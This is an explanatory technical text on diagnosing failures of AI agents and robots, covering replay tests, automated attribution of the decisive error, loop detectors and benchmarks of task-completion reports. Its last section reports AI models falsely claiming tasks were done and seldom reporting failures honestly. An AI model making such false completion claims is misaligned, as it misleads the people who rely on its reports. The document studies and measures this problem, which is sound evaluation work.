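Testing each step of this run with 20 corrected and 20 uncorrected replays would take 360 replays in total. For a VLA that makes 600 decisions, it would take 24,000. This is why the engineer marks likely steps first, and why replays of a VLA usually have to correct a whole stretch of movement at once.

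### The earliest error, the most damaging error and the first symptom

People who read the same log often disagree about where the failure began, and they may all be right. Suppose the robot opened the fridge door only halfway in step 2, which narrowed the arm's path and made the missed grasp in step 4 more likely. Nobody in the kitchen noticed a problem until step 8, when the gripper opened over the table and nothing came out. The half-open door is the earliest error, the missed grasp may be the most damaging, and the empty gripper is the first visible symptom.

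Replays can distinguish these cases. If correcting the door error raises successes from 3 to 9 of 20 and correcting the grasp error raises them to 14, both errors affect the outcome. The door error comes first, but the grasp error has the larger effect. If the door had left the arm enough room, correcting it would change nothing, so it would still be an error but not a decisive one.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, found the same ambiguity in logs of software agents. A chain of failures could start at one step, become visible at another and settle the outcome at a later one. They define the decisive error as the failure whose consequences best explain the bad result. It need not be the earliest failure because, they argue, capable agents often repair early mistakes themselves. The earliest harmful action is a good place for builders to add prevention, but any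 check needs to run before recovery becomes impossible.

### Why physical robots rarely allow exact replay

Replaying a failure is easier in simulation, because a simulator can put every object back where it was. In a real kitchen, someone has to place a carton by hand, and it never stands in exactly the same spot. The lighting also changes, the carton gets dented and the gripper pads wear down. Replaying a bad action can also break things. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) kept their tests of failing robot policies in simulation, partly because they could not bound the physical consequences in advance and partly to get repeatable starting conditions and matched pairs of runs.

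Runs of agents on live websites are also hard to compare step by step. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that sometimes tried to use buttons or search boxes that weren't on the page. To create matched pairs of good and bad choices, they took a valid action the agent had chosen and removed it from the agent's list of options. This produced the intended error in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged so much that they were no longer comparable after a single step. An engineer can still compare how often each version reaches the goal, but can't compare individual steps between the runs.

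On a physical robot, the engineer can instead reset the scene as closely as possible and repeat both versions many times, alternating between them so that wear and lighting affect both equally. The engineer can also feed the recorded images back into the policy to see which action it picks. This shows whether the choice was consistent, but not what would have happened next.

### How well automated attribution works

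Because replays are slow, several groups have asked language models to read the log and name the responsible step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first large test of this, the Who&When dataset. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent language-model systems, and three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, while some methods did worse than random guessing.

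The labels in Who&When are expert judgements, but replays can supply labels too. According to Papernotes' *AgenTracer*, an online summary of a 2025 system, the developers repaired steps in failed runs and replayed the runs until they found the earliest repair that reversed the result. They also damaged single steps in successful runs, so that they knew the cause of the failure in advance. The combined collection has more than 2,000 labelled runs of coding, mathematics and general assistance tasks, which they used to train a small model to find errors.

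*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025) annotates failures from household tasks in ALFWorld and from two sets of web and general-assistant tasks. It sorts errors by the part of the agent that failed: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Its method, AgentDebug, looks for the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback for another attempt. AgentDebug identified the right step 17% more often than the strongest alternative, and got every part of the diagnosis right 24% more often. Its feedback raised task success by a relative 26%, which would take an agent from 30% to about 38%, for example. Even an imperfect diagnosis is useful in these tasks because a wrong guess only wastes an attempt, but another attempt may have worse consequences for a robot that has just knocked over a glass.

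AgentScope, a system by Bi and colleagues, takes a more structured approach. It converts the log into a graph in which each step has a stated purpose, an action and a result. It then checks the graph against ten rules, one for each type of failure, and picks the violation that best explains the outcome.

Two of the rules matter most for robots. For a loop, the system takes a group of k consecutive steps,

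A = (nₜ₋ₖ, …, nₜ₋₁),

and the k steps that follow,

B = (nₜ, …, nₜ₊ₖ₋₁).

The rule registers a loop if B repeats A with no observable progress. With k = 2, for example, opening and closing the gripper twice in a row would count as a loop if the carton stayed on its shelf. To detect an action mismatch, the system compares each action with the purpose that the agent stated just before it. It checks whether the type of action fits the purpose, whether the agent chose a suitable tool and whether the action advances the task. It would be a mismatch if the agent said "I need to check the gripper" and then drove to the table.

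A language model applies these logic-like rules, deciding whether B "repeats" A or whether an action "fits" its purpose. The rules narrow the question the model has to answer and leave evidence a person can inspect, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. Diagnosing a 4-step log took about 25 seconds, and a 120-step log took about 750 seconds. The loop check was the slowest because it compares so many pairs of groups.

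To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata, a dataset of 303 runs of web and software agents. They took successful runs, introduced a failure into each and checked the results by hand. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the exact step that caused the failure. The ranges cover three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), none of which was given the task's correct solution.

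| Method | Who&When, automatically generated systems (126 logs) | Who&When, hand-built systems (58 logs) | AgentErrata (303 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 17–27% | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Model judges one step at a time | 15–34% | 16–24% | 1–18% |
| AgentScope | 25–37% | 22–26% | 30–35% |

AgentScope's clearest lead is on AgentErrata, but that test favours it because the researchers introduced the same ten types of failure that its rules detect. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, judging one step at a time did as well as AgentScope or slightly better. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which generally mark the first mistake. In many of its "wrong" answers, GPT-5.1 named a later step in the same chain, such as a failed check or the submission of the answer. Newer models may therefore not score higher on such a test, even if they are stronger.

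Methods for finding the wrong action often come close without identifying the exact step. With GPT-5.1, the simple method of reading the whole log found the exact step in 21% of the automatically generated cases and came within three steps in 79%. But these logs are fairly short, and a margin of three steps on each side covers up to seven steps. On AgentErrata, AgentScope with the same model came within three steps in 54% of runs and named the right type of failure in 46%.

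None of these tests used logs from a physical robot. A web agent's text log records nearly everything that happened, but a robot's log may not include the position error of a few millimetres that made the gripper miss. For now, a language model's diagnosis of a robot failure is best used to choose which checkpoints to replay.

A diagnosis is more useful when it covers many runs. *ProbeAgent* gives the example of one agent that analyses data but never exports the requested CSV file, and another that queries a database but never exports the JSON file. These seemingly separate bugs share one error, finishing the computation without delivering the output. *ProbeAgent* uses such an explanation to write new executable tests and check whether the agent fails them too. A robot that drives off without the milk could be tested the same way, by asking it to fetch a mug, a sponge and a spoon.

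### Measuring how errors spread and fade

Replay concerns one run. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, propose two metrics that describe how errors behave across many runs. Both start by marking each step t with eₜ = 1 if the action was an error and eₜ = 0 if it wasn't. The error propagation rate at a distance of k steps is

EPRₖ = P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) − P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 0).

If robots make an error in 50% of cases three steps after a mistake, but in only 10% of cases three steps after a correct action, EPR₃ is 0.4.

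The propagation attenuation coefficient measures how quickly the risk of further errors falls after a mistake:

PAC = −slope of ln P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) against k.

If the chance of another error is 40% after one step, 20% after two and 10% after three, it halves with each step, and PAC is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the chance stays at 40%, PAC is 0.

Neither metric proves that one error caused another. Suppose half the runs take place in a tidy kitchen, where 5% of actions are errors, and half in a cluttered one, where 40% are, and that no error affects any other. EPR is then about 0.18 at every distance, because an error is a sign that the robot is in the cluttered kitchen, where more errors are likely anyway. PAC is 0 both for a robot with a steady 5% error rate and no cascades and for a robot that never stops failing. How errors are marked also matters, because Zeng and colleagues count departures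 from a reference solution as errors, and a different route can work.

ReCAPA is a training method meant to keep small errors from spreading. It represents a run at three levels: single actions, subgoals such as "clean the table", and the whole task. During training, a network predicts a representation of the subgoal from the actions, and a representation of the whole run from the subgoals. A language model writes plausible but wrong continuations, such as drying a plate before washing it, and the network learns to tell the true continuation from these. Additional training terms keep actions and runs close to the meaning of the instruction. When the trained agent acts, it scores several candidate actions against the current subgoal and the overall task, and tries again if none fits well enough.

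On household tasks in the OmniGibson simulator, ReCAPA's EPR at ten steps was 0.082, compared with about 0.3 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 and above 0.45 for Claude 4 Sonnet. ReCAPA's task score there was 50.6, and the next best was GPT-4o mini's 46.7. Across OmniGibson and a set of Minecraft tasks, ReCAPA averaged 58.65, which is 4.5 points above the best competitor, GPT-4o mini, at 54.15. Zeng and colleagues report a lead of 5.65 points, but that is the gap to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AI2-THOR, another household simulator, ReCAPA succeeded in 75% of tasks and the next best system in 68%.

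Removing the multi-level prediction lowered the OmniGibson score from 50.6 to 42.7 and success on AI2-THOR from 75% to 63%. The component clearly helps, but it is harder to tell from scores alone whether it contains errors or prevents them, and the EPR comparison sets a system trained for such tasks against general-purpose models. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that ReCAPA corrects only at the points where it scores actions, so small deviations can build up in between.

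### When no single action is to blame

That kind of build-up is a problem for the idea of a decisive error. Li and colleagues studied robot policies that learn to predict future images along with their movements, and disturbed the policies' camera images. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, one policy's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. At each decision, they compared the movement the policy chose from the disturbed image with the one it would have chosen from the clean image. The differences persisted throughout the runs and added up to substantially more in failed runs than in successful ones.

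In one example, the arm first moved to the right area. It then drifted, knocked over nearby objects, failed to get a stable grip on the second object and never finished the task. Li and colleagues conclude that such failures often come more from gradual drift than from one bad action.

This evidence is a limited test of whether failures have a single cause. The disturbance returned at every decision, which almost guaranteed repeated errors, whereas a robot that misses a carton in an ordinary kitchen may have only one thing go wrong. Failed runs had larger total differences, but they could still contain a decisive moment. Knocking over the objects may have been one, and a replay that corrected the arm's path just before the collision might have saved the run.

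To tell a single decisive error from drift, an engineer can adapt the replay test by correcting 1, then 5, then 20 consecutive movements from the same checkpoint. If correcting one movement brings most of the gain, the run had a decisive error. If success rises only as the corrected stretch gets longer, wherever in the run that stretch begins, the failure came from drift. Repairing a single action won't help much with drift, but more frequent correction or a policy that copes better with poor images might.

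## Detecting and breaking a behavioural loop

A loop is worth catching during the run, rather than afterwards, when an engineer looks for the decisive error. Every repeat uses up time, and the last few actions in the log are often enough to show the pattern.

### A rule for spotting repetition

Albinhassan and colleagues use a rule that a program can apply to the list of requests a planner has made. A run contains a persistent loop if the planner makes the same request at least five times in a row, or alternates between two requests for six steps. If aₜ is the request at step t, the program registers a loop at step t when

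aₜ = aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₂ = aₜ₋₃ = aₜ₋₄,

or when

aₜ = aₜ₋₂ = aₜ₋₄ and aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₃ = aₜ₋₅, with aₜ ≠ aₜ₋₁.

To apply it, the program keeps two counts, one for identical requests in a row and one for the length of the current alternation. Here is how they develop in an invented log of the milk task:

| Step | Request | Result | Identical in a row | Length of alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk to fridge | success | 1 | 1 |
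| 2 | open fridge | success | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | grab milk | failed | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | grab milk | failed | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | turn left | success | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | turn right | success | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | turn left | success | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | turn right | success | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | turn left | success | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | turn right | success | 1 | 6 (loop) |

The program detects the loop at step 10. Only two actions in this log failed, so counting failures alone would have shown little sign of a problem.

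The rule can also stop a sensible retry. Suppose the carton is deep in the fridge, and after each miss the robot measures the distance between its fingers and the carton: 5 cm, then 4, 3, 2 and 1. The planner has made the same request five times, so the program registers a loop just before the grasp that would have worked. This is less of a problem in the simulators that Albinhassan and colleagues used, where a failed action leaves the scene unchanged and the same request from the same spot will normally fail again.

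The rule misses longer loops. For example, a robot might open the fridge, fail to grab the milk, close the fridge, walk to the table, walk back and start again. It never makes the same request twice in a row or alternates between two requests, so the loop can continue until time runs out. AgentScope's rule from the previous section would detect this loop because it compares longer groups of actions. It also requires a lack of progress, so it wouldn't flag a robot that repeats the same four or five requests as it puts away five cartons.

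### Adding a test for progress

A test for progress has to measure something suited to the task, such as the number of cartons put away, the distance between the gripper and the carton, or how much of the home the camera has covered.

The detector should look at the best value so far rather than the change since the last step. In the slow loop, opening the fridge brings the robot closer to the goal and closing it undoes the gain, so a step-by-step comparison would find some progress in every round. Let bₜ be the best progress up to step t. The detector then registers a loop when the last k actions repeat the k before them and

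bₜ − bₜ₋ₖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a small margin for measurement noise. With k = 5, it catches the slow loop at the end of the second round. It leaves the robot with the cartons alone, because each round puts another one away, and it leaves the retry alone if δ is half a centimetre. For single actions a builder would still want to allow two or three attempts, since a plain second try is often reasonable. With that allowance, the detector would register the turning in the table at step 8, provided the later turns showed the camera nothing new.

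A learned movement policy makes no named requests, so a detector for one has to compare arm positions or images instead.

### What models do after a failed action

Albinhassan and colleagues applied their rule to three Qwen3.5 models that chose one action at a time from a first-person picture. They tested the models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. VirtualHome had 200 tasks, such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher, and a limit of 20 steps. ALFWorld had 134 tasks and a limit of 55 steps. After an action failed, the model received a message that the action was invalid or out of reach, that the view had not changed, and that it should try a different action next.

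| Simulator | Parameters | Tasks with a failed action | Failures followed by the same request | Success in affected tasks | Tasks with a persistent loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 4 billion | 64.5% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 45.5% |
| VirtualHome | 9 billion | 53.5% | 33.0% | 9.3% | 79.5% |
| VirtualHome | 27 billion | 29.0% | 8.3% | 37.9% | 9.5% |
| ALFWorld | 4 billion | 73.9% | 71.8% | 1.0% | 94.8% |
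| ALFWorld | 9 billion | 79.9% | 41.7% | 5.6% | 72.4% |
| ALFWorld | 27 billion | 75.4% | 18.4% | 25.7% | 42.5% |

Immediately after a message telling it to try something else, the smallest model repeated the failed request about three times out of four. The largest model seldom did so in VirtualHome, and it recovered far more of the affected tasks. But in ALFWorld, even the 27-billion-parameter model looped in 42.5% of tasks.

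An agent can also loop without repeating the failed request. Embodied-R1.5, a model trained specifically for robots, repeated a failed request in only 4.6% of cases in VirtualHome, yet it looped in 58% of tasks. In one recorded run, it reached an appliance, failed to operate it, and then kept switching between views.

The 9-billion-parameter model was an exception, looping far more often in VirtualHome than the smaller model even though it repeated fewer failed requests. Albinhassan and colleagues explain that the simulator ends a run after too many failed actions. A weak model may reach that cut-off before it can loop, while a somewhat better one picks actions that work but don't advance the task, and continues until the step limit.

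The cut-off can't account for the whole gap. It ended 16.0% of runs for the smallest model and 13.0% for the middle one, a small difference. The smallest model also signalled completion too early in 7.0% of runs. Even if all the runs shortened in either way had looped, its loop rate would have been 68.5%, still well below 79.5%.

An agent can loop even when none of its actions fail. The middle model had a failed action in 53.5% of tasks but a loop in 79.5%, so in at least 26% of tasks it looped without a failed action. A loop detector therefore shouldn't wait for an error message.

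### Loops among the strongest models

Those Qwen models are small by current standards. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on simulated bricks and mechanical puzzles. The models received pictures of the scene with rulers in it, but no coordinates, and had up to 100 turns to move the camera and the parts. When a part hit something, the simulator stopped the movement, restored the last valid position and, in most tasks, returned a picture with the point of contact marked in colour.

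Shi and colleagues then sorted 227 failed runs by nine of the models. (The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, solved every task it completed, and server errors cut off the rest.) Each run received the first label in this list that fitted:

| Label | Rule | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | The run ended in a mistake that could not be undone, such as a wrong final answer | 6% |
| Near miss | At least 75% of the way to the goal | 10% |
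| Collision loop | Collisions in at least 40% of turns | 24% |
| Observation loop | At least 60% of actions were camera moves | 22% |
| Early stop | The model gave up within 60 turns | 7% |
| Stalled | Everything else | 30% |

The two kinds of loop add up to 46%, but this figure ranged from 26% to 62% under the other thresholds that Shi and colleagues tried. Loops were most common in tasks that required precise movement through narrow gaps, where they made up 60% of failures. In tasks that asked for a working mechanism, such as a gear train, 12 of the 14 failed runs stalled rather than looped.

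Neither loop label requires the model to repeat anything, and two successful runs would have met the rule for a loop if they had failed. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 had to guide a ring along a wire hidden behind a screen. It collided 15 times in 34 turns (44%), using each contact to work out where the wire ran. In the other, on a different task, GPT-6 Astra made 69 camera moves and 17 moves of the part, so about 80% of its actions were camera moves. Qwen 3.8 Max tried the same method as Claude on the hidden wire, but it misread the direction of a slope and collided 93 times without finishing. Unless the collision count is very high, it is not enough on its own to distinguish probing from being stuck, so these labels need a progress test as much as the simpler rule does.

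Repeated collisions are better evidence of stuck behaviour. Depending on the model, 44% to 71% of collisions were followed by another on the next turn, although the picture usually marked the contact.

Shi and colleagues also gave the three strongest models a correct high-level plan for eight tasks, but the models still collided 5.2 times per run, the same as without it. When the models also received the exact position of the part at every turn, collisions fell to 0.5. Four weaker models collided 21.5 times without the plan, 28.0 times with it, and 4.6 times with both the plan and the positions. These models mostly kept hitting things because they didn't know precisely where the things were, and an instruction to try something different would not have given them that information.

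### The lockbox experiment

The mechanical puzzle mentioned earlier, on which worse observations led to more success, was a lockbox. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) used a wooden board with four movable parts, some of which block others. The model picks one part at a time and has 20 steps to free the target part. It must learn from its failures which parts block which.

On a real robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images, images with depth, or an exact written description of the parts. It needed 11 steps to reach that success rate with plain images and 15 with the description, even though it misread the result of its own action 21.7% of the time from images and only 4.9% of the time from the description.

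To test whether the misreadings themselves were helping, Zenkri and Brock used a simulated lockbox that reported the result of each action in text, and chose GPT-4o because it was cheaper. They reversed each reported result with a set probability, the noise level, and ran 30 trials at each of seven levels from 0% to 60%. Success rose from 23.3% without noise to about two thirds at 40% noise, then fell at higher levels.

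Zenkri and Brock also counted loops, using a looser definition than Albinhassan and colleagues. They counted any sequence of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials without noise contained a loop. The share was lowest at 40% noise, where success peaked, and was about 26% lower than without noise. Groups of trials with more loops tended to succeed less (correlation −0.69). Zenkri and Brock suggest that when a part won't budge, an accurate report repeats the same input and gives the model no reason to choose differently, while a false report changes the input.

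That mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers varied only the noise, which may have raised success in another way. For instance, a false report that a part had moved might lead the model to test other parts it had wrongly ruled out.

Some of the correlation also comes from the way they counted loops. A successful trial ends early, which leaves less time for repetition. By a rough calculation, a player who picked among the four parts at random for all 20 steps would repeat some three-action sequence in about four trials out of five, which is close to GPT-4o's rate without noise. In a trial that ended after eight steps, the chance would be below one in five. Anything that helped the model solve the puzzle sooner would therefore have reduced the loop count, even if loops did no harm.

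The real-robot trials don't fit neatly with the theory that moderate noise helps either. With depth images, o1 misread more results than with plain images (26.8%), so it should have been faster, but it was mostly slower. Ten trials per condition can't settle much, though. Zenkri and Brock present the link between loops and success as an association, and note that both models are out of date.

A direct test would keep every report accurate and force the model to pick a different part whenever a detector found a loop. If success rose as much as it did with noise, loops would be the likely cause of the failures. Forcing a different choice would also be safer for a household robot than reversing reports. Reversing the report of a missed grasp would record "gripper holds milk", and the robot might stop looping but wrongly report the task as done.

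### Planning with explicit preconditions

Albinhassan and colleagues found a more reliable way to keep a planner out of loops. Their two-phase method prevents it from writing impossible actions.

In the exploration phase, a vision-language model looks for the objects the task involves. It chooses from a short list of skills, such as going somewhere, opening something or looking around. A conventional program can remove places from the list once the model has inspected them. A fact such as "milk is in the fridge" enters the record only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

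In the planning phase, a language model writes the whole plan without seeing any more images. As it writes, a program tracks the state each action would produce, using the preconditions and effects introduced in the first section. The program lets the model continue only with text that spells out an action whose preconditions hold. While the fridge is open in the tracked state, for example, the model can't write "open fridge" again, which prevents it from repeating the action five times in a row.

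It could still write "open fridge, close fridge, open fridge", because each of those actions is possible when its turn comes. A search procedure deals with this by trying out many continuations and scoring the resulting plans. A plan π that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets

V(π) = −h(s, G) − λ|π|,

where h estimates how far the final state s is from the goal G, |π| is the length of the plan and λ sets the penalty for length. Opening and closing the fridge makes the plan longer without bringing the goal nearer, so its score drops.

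Both parts seem to matter when tasks are hard. With the 27-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the planner succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with neither part, 32.3% with the preconditions alone, 29.2% with the search alone and 95.5% with both. VirtualHome's tasks are shorter, and the planner succeeded in 98.5% of them with the preconditions alone.

Across all three model sizes, the full method succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld. When the same models chose actions directly from pictures, they succeeded in 5.5% to 62.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 1.5% to 26.9% in ALFWorld.

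Part of that gap comes from information that only the new method received. Albinhassan and colleagues supplied it with the preconditions and effects of every action, general facts about the simulated world, and a formal statement of the goal, which a program derived from the benchmark's annotations. The method didn't get the layout of the rooms, the identity of individual objects or a list of the actions possible at each moment. The direct models got the goal in words and the list of action types, but not the preconditions and effects. These rules are fixed and known in a simulator, but someone who wanted to use the method in a real kitchen would have to write them, including awkward ones such as when the arm can reach the back of a shelf.

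The method also does much more to prevent errors than to recover from them. Its finished plan runs from start to end without feedback. That works in these simulators, where an action normally succeeds if its preconditions hold. The remaining failures came mostly from the exploration phase, such as when the model overlooked a fork that blended into the tabletop. A real gripper can miss a carton even when every precondition holds, and this robot would then drive to the table and carry out the placing step without the carton. To recover, it would have to check the result of each action and replan from the corrected facts.

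### Steering a search away from old ground

MetaNav, a system by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Wandering*, does react during the run. It addresses robots that search a home for an object and keep returning to rooms they have already seen. Like many such systems, it builds a map and chooses among frontiers, the places where explored space borders on unexplored space. It gives each frontier f a score:

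U(f) = α·s(f) − β·c(f) − γ·p(f).

Here s is a vision-language model's rating of how promising the frontier looks, c is the distance to it, p is a penalty for having been nearby recently, and α, β and γ are weights. The penalty adds up a contribution from every earlier position:

p(f) = Σ λ^(t−τ) · exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where t − τ is the number of steps since the robot was at that position and d is its distance from the frontier. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, makes old visits count less, and σ sets how far the penalty reaches. If λ is 0.9 and σ is 1 metre, a visit two steps ago to a point 1 metre away adds 0.49, while a visit 20 steps ago to the frontier itself adds only 0.12.

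Suppose the pantry door looks promising (s = 0.8) and is close (c = 0.2), but the robot has just spent several steps there (p = 2.5). The hallway looks less promising (s = 0.5) and is farther away (c = 0.6), but the robot has hardly been near it (p = 0.1). With weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.2, the pantry scores 0.24 and the hallway 0.30. MetaNav therefore goes to the hallway, whereas a robot that followed only the model's rating would return to the pantry. MetaNav keeps to its choice for up to three steps before scoring the frontiers again.

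Sometimes the penalty isn't enough, so MetaNav also has a progress test. At each step it measures how much the unexplored space on the map has shrunk. If the reduction stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, MetaNav pauses and asks a language model what went wrong. A minimum interval between pauses prevents repeated queries. The model gets the task, a summary of the run and the details of recent steps, and writes a short correction rule that states what to avoid, what to try instead, and the evidence for both. MetaNav adds this rule to the prompt for later ratings.

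On GOAT-Bench, a simulated search through homes, MetaNav found 71.4% of its targets, compared with 69.1% for 3D-Mem, the best earlier system. MetaNav's success rate fell to 66.3%, below 3D-Mem's, without the correction rules, and to 64.9% when it chose frontiers by the model's rating alone. On HM3D-OVON, another search test, MetaNav scored 46.1% and its best competitor 45.2%, but the competitor took more efficient routes. On questions that require looking around a home, MetaNav scored 58.3% and 3D-Mem 52.6%.

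MetaNav made about two corrections per run, each taking 5.75 seconds on average, so they took around 11 seconds in total. Its ordinary model calls took much longer overall, at about 21 per run and 5.4 seconds each. Because MetaNav doesn't call the model at every step, it made 25.1 calls per run in all, about a fifth fewer than 3D-Mem's 31.6.

The amount of history the agent kept made a large difference to its success rate, which was highest with details of the last five steps. With only two steps, success dropped to 60.5%, lower than with no correction rules at all, although the ordinary ratings use the same history and may have worsened too. With 50 steps, success was 68.7%, perhaps because the model had trouble picking out what mattered from such a long record.

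Lyu and colleagues show routes on which 3D-Mem goes back and forth while MetaNav moves on. However, their scores measure success and route length, not how many loops the corrections ended. The correction is also only advice in a prompt, which the model may not follow. In contrast, the planner of Albinhassan and colleagues can't choose impossible actions, because the program removes them from its options.

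MetaNav's measure of progress would need changing for the milk task, because a robot reaching into the fridge uncovers hardly any new space even when the grasp is going well. The trigger would interrupt it needlessly. Once the robot has found the milk, a builder could measure progress by the distance between the gripper and the carton instead. The robot would still need a limit on how many corrections to try before giving up.

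## Checking a robot's claim that the task is done

When a robot reports that a task is done, its control loop ends and nothing later in the run can correct a mistake, whereas a robot stuck in a loop is still working on the task. For example, if a robot bringing milk to the table misses the carton but records a successful grasp, its last chance to discover that the gripper is empty is just before it reports that the milk is on the table.

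### Four endings and two scores

Suppose a robot is asked to put milk on the table. In a correct completion, the milk is on the table and the robot reports success. In a false completion, the robot reports success but the milk is somewhere else. In a missed completion, the milk is on the table but the robot reports failure or never reports. In an honest report of failure, the milk isn't on the table and the robot reports failure. In a failure without a claim, the run reaches its step limit with the milk still in the fridge and no report.

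Chen and colleagues score each run of their VIGIL benchmark twice. For a run τ that ends in state s_T with the last action a_T, and a goal G,

W(τ) = 1 if G holds in s_T, and 0 otherwise;

B(τ) = 1 if G holds in s_T, a_T is a report, and the report matches s_T, and 0 otherwise.

W measures whether the robot changed the world as asked, and B also requires it to report this correctly. Here are three invented robots that each try the milk task ten times:

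| Ending | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Missed completion | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False completion | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Honest report of failure | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure without a report | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| W | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| W − B | 0 | 0 | 30 points |

All three robots have the same B. Robot 3 delivers the milk twice as often as the others but fails to report half of its deliveries, which shows up as a gap between W and B. Most people would much rather own Robot 1 than Robot 2, but the gap doesn't distinguish them, because only runs that reached the goal can add to it, and false completions are runs that didn't. A robot that claimed success at the end of every run would have no gap on a task like this one.

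### What VIGIL found

VIGIL has 1,000 simulated episodes, 125 of each of eight kinds. Four kinds are short tests of one ability: clicking on a named object, walking up to one, finding one that is out of view, or reporting whether one is open or closed, or on or off. The other four combine these abilities, with limits of 25 to 40 steps. Besides the current picture, the model gets a text history of up to 20 steps. To end an episode itself, the model must file a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "open" and a short justification. According to the prompt, seeing an object or attempting an action isn't enough to claim success.

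Chen and colleagues tested 20 models this way. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, with W scores of 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but never filed a report in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the home. On the clicking task, it clicked the right object in 79.2% of episodes but got full credit in only 16.0%.

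More time would probably not have helped much, because when models correctly reported a success, they did so an average of one or two steps after reaching the goal. Step-by-step reasoning may help. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-VL-32B reached the goal less often (30.7% against 39.2%) but had a higher B score (26.4% against 18.9%).

Models sometimes lose credit for reasons that have little to do with their judgement. RoboBrain2.5-4B had the object in view in 94.4% of the open-or-closed episodes but scored zero on all of them, because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of saying whether the object was open or closed.

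Ranking by the number of false success reports gives a different order from ranking by the gap. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation that leaves out the open-or-closed tasks, where "success" is never the right answer.

| Model | W | B | W − B (points) | False success reports in 1,000 episodes | Share of success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 225 | 33% |
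| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 353 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 650 | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 49 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, had a gap of only 4.1 points, but about four in five of its success reports were false. InternVL had by far the largest gap, and its success reports were about as trustworthy as Gemini's.

The models rarely reported their failures honestly. Gemini missed the goal in 423 episodes and reported the failure in about six. Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 748 and reported the failure in about 13. Both estimates come from subtracting the model's correct and false reports from all the reports it filed. B gives no credit for honest reports of failure, so a builder who cares about honesty has to count each type of ending separately.

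### Does an earlier wrong action cause the false report?

For ten of the models, Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the task was done when the model falsely reported success. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of these reports came when the robot had made no progress, meaning that it was no closer to the target, had changed nothing relevant and had achieved no part of the goal. Few or none came when more than three quarters of the task was done.

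This seems to count against the idea that false completion is the end of a cascade. In the milk example, the robot does many things correctly before and after its missed grasp, then reports a delivery because it assumed the grasp had worked. The typical VIGIL robot, by contrast, had achieved nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have misjudged the scene, or that reporting success may just be its usual way of ending an episode. In the second case, no earlier action needs to have gone wrong.

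However, a robot can make zero progress even if it tried to do the task. If it tries to open a fridge from too far away, the door stays shut and progress stays at zero. If it then reports success, the failed attempt may well be the reason. The clicking task has only one action besides the report, so clicking the wrong object and then reporting success also counts as zero progress, though it is about the shortest possible cascade. The figure therefore rules out the explanation that the robot nearly finishes and overlooks a last detail, but it doesn't rule out that the robot assumes a failed action worked.

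A builder could separate the two explanations by sorting the zero-progress reports into runs where the robot tried and failed and runs where it never tried. For the runs where it tried, the builder could then restore the situation just after the failure, tell the robot accurately that the attempt failed, and see whether it still claims success.

### What changed when the robot learned that an action had failed

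The rerun with the "too far away" and "path blocked" signals, described in the first section, comes close to this. Most of the models reached the goal more often, and eight of the ten made fewer identical repeated attempts at using an object. In MiMo-Embodied-7B, for example, these repeats fell from 4.2 to 0.4 per episode.

The effect on final reports varied much more across models. B rose by 12 to 13 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.8, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, but by at most 3 points for the other six models. Chen and colleagues explain that the first four already tended to report success when they achieved it, so reaching the goal more often was enough to raise B. For Qwen3.6-27B, the signals also reduced missed completions, since B rose by 12.1 points and W by only 8.0.

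InternVL ran into obstacles 7.4 times per episode, down from 11.9, but the rate at which it failed to report stayed about the same.

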